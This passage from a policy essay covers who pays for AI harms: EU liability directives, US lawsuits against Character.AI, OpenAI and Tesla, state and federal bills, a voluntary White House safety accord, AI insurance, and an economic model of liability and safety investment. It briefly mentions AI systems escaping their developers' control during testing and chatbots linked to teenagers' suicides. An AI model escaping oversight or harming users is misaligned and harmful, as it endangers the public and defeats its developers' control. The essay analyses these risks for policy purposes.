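If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or European representative is also liable, so people harmed by an American or Chinese product can sue someone in the EU. If everyone liable is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money, but victims bear the loss where no scheme exists.

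The directive also exempts a company that proves it never put the product on the market or into service, so it would probably not cover harm from a system that escaped during a lab's own tests. This matters in a race because a lab that never launches anything can still do harm, as in the models where every developer can cause a disaster.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases in which victims have to prove fault. It would have helped victims, including businesses, get evidence and link a company's carelessness to what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2025 in which Socialists and Greens demanded a new liability law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover testing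 and development as well.

### American courts

In the United States, state law mostly determines who would pay. A victim can sue a developer for negligence or for selling a defective product, and courts are still deciding how well either claim fits AI.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let her sue Google, which she accused of supplying part of the technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how to divide the loss.

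In another case, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Courts are badly placed to decide how fast a whole field should move, but here they could compare the company's conduct with its own plan. But if companies lose such cases, they have a reason to plan shorter tests.

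Juries can also divide a loss between the maker of a system and the person using it. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot software. Tesla's share of the compensation was about \$43 million, and the jury added \$200 million in punitive damages.

None of these cases resembles a catastrophe. If terrorists used an AI model to make a pathogen, the lab would argue that their crime caused the deaths, and the victims would have to persuade a court that the lab should have foreseen the attack. After a cyberattack, many businesses would recover nothing, because most states restrict negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money. The public would probably bear most of the loss from either attack.

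Some scholars want to treat AI agents that act by themselves like employees. An employer must pay when an employee commits a tort, a wrong for which the victim can sue, so whoever uses an agent would pay for its torts. But the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the employer's liability depends on a tort by the employee, and that it is unclear how software without legal duties could commit one.

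### Bills that would move the loss

Lawmakers in California and Congress have tried to shift losses in opposite directions:

| Measure | Status | Who would bear more of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers that failed to take reasonable care against a disaster |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Developers and users of AI, who can't escape by arguing that the system acted autonomously |
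| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the US Senate in 2025 | Developers, under a federal product liability law |
| RISE Act | Introduced in the US Senate in 2025 | Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI, or their clients |
| California SB 813 | Introduced in 2025 | Victims, if a private body had certified the developer |

None of these would make all developers share a loss, as the owners of American reactors do.

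A draft Anthropic bill that Politico published in October 2026 is mainly about stopping a dangerous model before it does harm. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than \$1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

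Anthropic's draft bill would override state laws, such as California's SB 53, that regulate frontier AI (the most advanced models). SB 53 lets the state fine developers but doesn't give victims damages. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess the labs, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves.

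Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court would have to consider the harm done by blocking a model, but not the harm done by leaving it available. He thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a developer. Anthropic has defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over \$1 billion*, but has promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

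These provisions don't make anyone else pay for a disaster. A developer would still owe whatever damages state law required. But if the government needed longer to stop a dangerous model, the public would be exposed to it for longer.

### Audits without penalties

For now, federal policy relies mainly on companies' voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and supervision by company boards. President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

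The accord is voluntary. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop AI, and in Gan's calibration it doesn't slow the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

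The accord doesn't change the rules on who pays for a loss, but it could affect what courts count as careful. A lab that promised an audit and skipped it would have trouble arguing that the audit was unnecessary. A lab that passed would present the result as proof of care, though a court wouldn't have to accept it. In 1932 Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though few tug owners supplied them. By the same reasoning, a court could find that all the labs were testing too little.

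### What insurers will cover

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Several large insurers had already asked regulators to approve exclusions of their own. A firm with such a clause in its policy has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, and if it can't, the victims aren't compensated.

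Specialist insurers cover part of this risk. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty chatbots. These policies mostly suit limited losses at one company. Insurers worry more about a single fault in a model that thousands of companies use. If 10,000 of them each claimed \$1 million in the same week, insurers would owe \$10 billion, and they couldn't offset it with premiums from customers whose AI had worked.

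The labs have little insurance against a disaster. In late 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to \$300 million of insurance for AI risks, less than a third of the smallest property loss that would count as catastrophic under Anthropic's draft. Neither the EU directive nor any American federal law requires AI companies to buy insurance.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, told California's advisers on AI policy that insurance complements clear liability but can't replace it. A company that expects to owe nothing has no reason to buy liability insurance, so a law that relied on insurers to supervise AI companies would first have to make those companies liable.

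### When the developer passes the bill back

Moving liability from the firms that use AI to the developer may change less than lawmakers expect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that licenses a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. The analysis concerns everyday errors like bad advice, not catastrophes.

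The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm can add safety training of its own before competing for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output, before the fee, is

$$a+\frac{b}{(k+n^\rho)^\beta}.$$

Here $n$ is the provider's safety training and $k$ is the firm's own. The cost with a perfectly trained model is $a$, and $b$ measures how much accidents add to that cost when training is imperfect. The exponent $\rho$ measures how well the provider's training carries over to the firm's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly training prevents accidents.

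In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider still invests in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model. But it tends to invest less than would be best for the industry, because bargaining gives it only part of what its training saves the firms.

Suppose a travel agency pays its AI provider a fee of 10 cents per conversation, and accidents cost the agency another 3 cents. If a new law makes the provider pay for the accidents instead, the fee rises to 13 cents. The agency still spends 13 cents in total, the provider still keeps 10 cents after paying for accidents, and neither has more reason to invest in safety than before.

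This result holds only if the provider and the agency bargain over the agency's safety training as well as the fee. If the provider couldn't check that training, an agency that no longer paid for accidents would have less reason to do it. Moving liability to the provider could then make the chatbot less safe.

A law that creates new liability, instead of moving what already exists, has two opposite effects. The incentive to invest in safety is proportional to

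$$(1-a-a_p-w)(b+b_p),$$

where $w$ is the cost of running the model, $b_p$ is the part of the provider's new liability that training can reduce, and $a_p$ is the part that it can't. The first factor is the gap between the most that any customer would pay, set at 1, and the cost of supplying the product with a perfectly trained model. New liability makes safety training more valuable, but it also makes the business smaller.

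Suppose the gap is 50 cents and $b$ is 1 cent. If the law adds half a cent that training can reduce and 1 cent that it can't, the incentive rises by 47 percent. If it adds a tenth of a cent that training can reduce and 6 cents that it can't, the incentive falls by about 3 percent. Liability therefore works best for accidents that the developer knows how to prevent.

The model has no prize for arriving first, so it can't show whether liability would slow a race. A provider would also pass on only part of the cost of a catastrophe to its clients. If it had \$10 billion in assets, it would have no reason to charge them for the other \$90 billion of a \$100 billion disaster, because it would never pay that part. Its fee would therefore understate the cost of AI, and the public would bear the rest.

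### Strict liability, a safe harbor or regulation

Van Sparrentak argues for treating AI companies like other manufacturers. She told the European Parliament that if a phone charger explodes in someone's house, nobody calls it innovative, and the manufacturer has to pay. Weil would go further and add punitive damages for disasters that nearly happened. Strict liability is attractive in a race because the developer pays for the harm and has to work out for itself how many months of testing are enough, so a court doesn't have to.

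But a charger does one job, whereas a general AI model does thousands, often for people its developer knows nothing about. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm from all those uses while collecting only part of the benefit. Suppose a free medical chatbot earns its developer \$5 per patient in advertising, improves each patient's health by an amount worth \$100 and does \$10 of harm on average. The developer would have to charge patients or shut the chatbot down, and some patients who couldn't pay would be worse off. This supports subsidizing useful services more than it supports excusing careless ones from liability, but a government would have to provide the subsidy.

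Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed a safe harbor in 2025. Private bodies with government licenses would certify labs that met their safety standards, and victims couldn't sue a certified lab when someone else misused its model. Labs would know in advance what they had to do and would have a strong reason to let outsiders inspect them.

Certifiers might compete for customers by asking for less. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that the evaluators in Anthropic's draft would offer "the least bothersome audits available". A certificate that blocked lawsuits would be worth even more to a lab, so labs would be more tempted to shop for an easy one. Ball answers that the government could revoke a lax certifier's license, but that would again require a regulator that can judge safety. A firm that meets the standard also keeps the whole prize, as in Kim's vaccine race, so it has more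 reason to hurry.

The EU directive avoids part of this problem. If a company breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective. Following the rules doesn't protect the company in the same way, unless the rules themselves caused the defect.

Others would rely on regulation. A regulator can act before anyone gets hurt, and its orders work even against a lab that could not pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member of the European Parliament, argues that Europe already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. Authorities began enforcing its rules in August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). In the United States, LawAI called a draft of the Great American AI Act the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but wanted stronger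 federal powers and more room for state laws.

Regulation does not compensate victims, however. Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, so an injured person still has to sue. Rules can also be late or too weak. EU lawmakers have already postponed a core part of the AI Act, and Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set safety standards for models. If such a law replaced liability, a lab that complied with inadequate rules would have no further legal consequences to fear. A regulator could limit the speed of every lab at once, which no court can do, but neither the AI Act nor the White House Accord does that.
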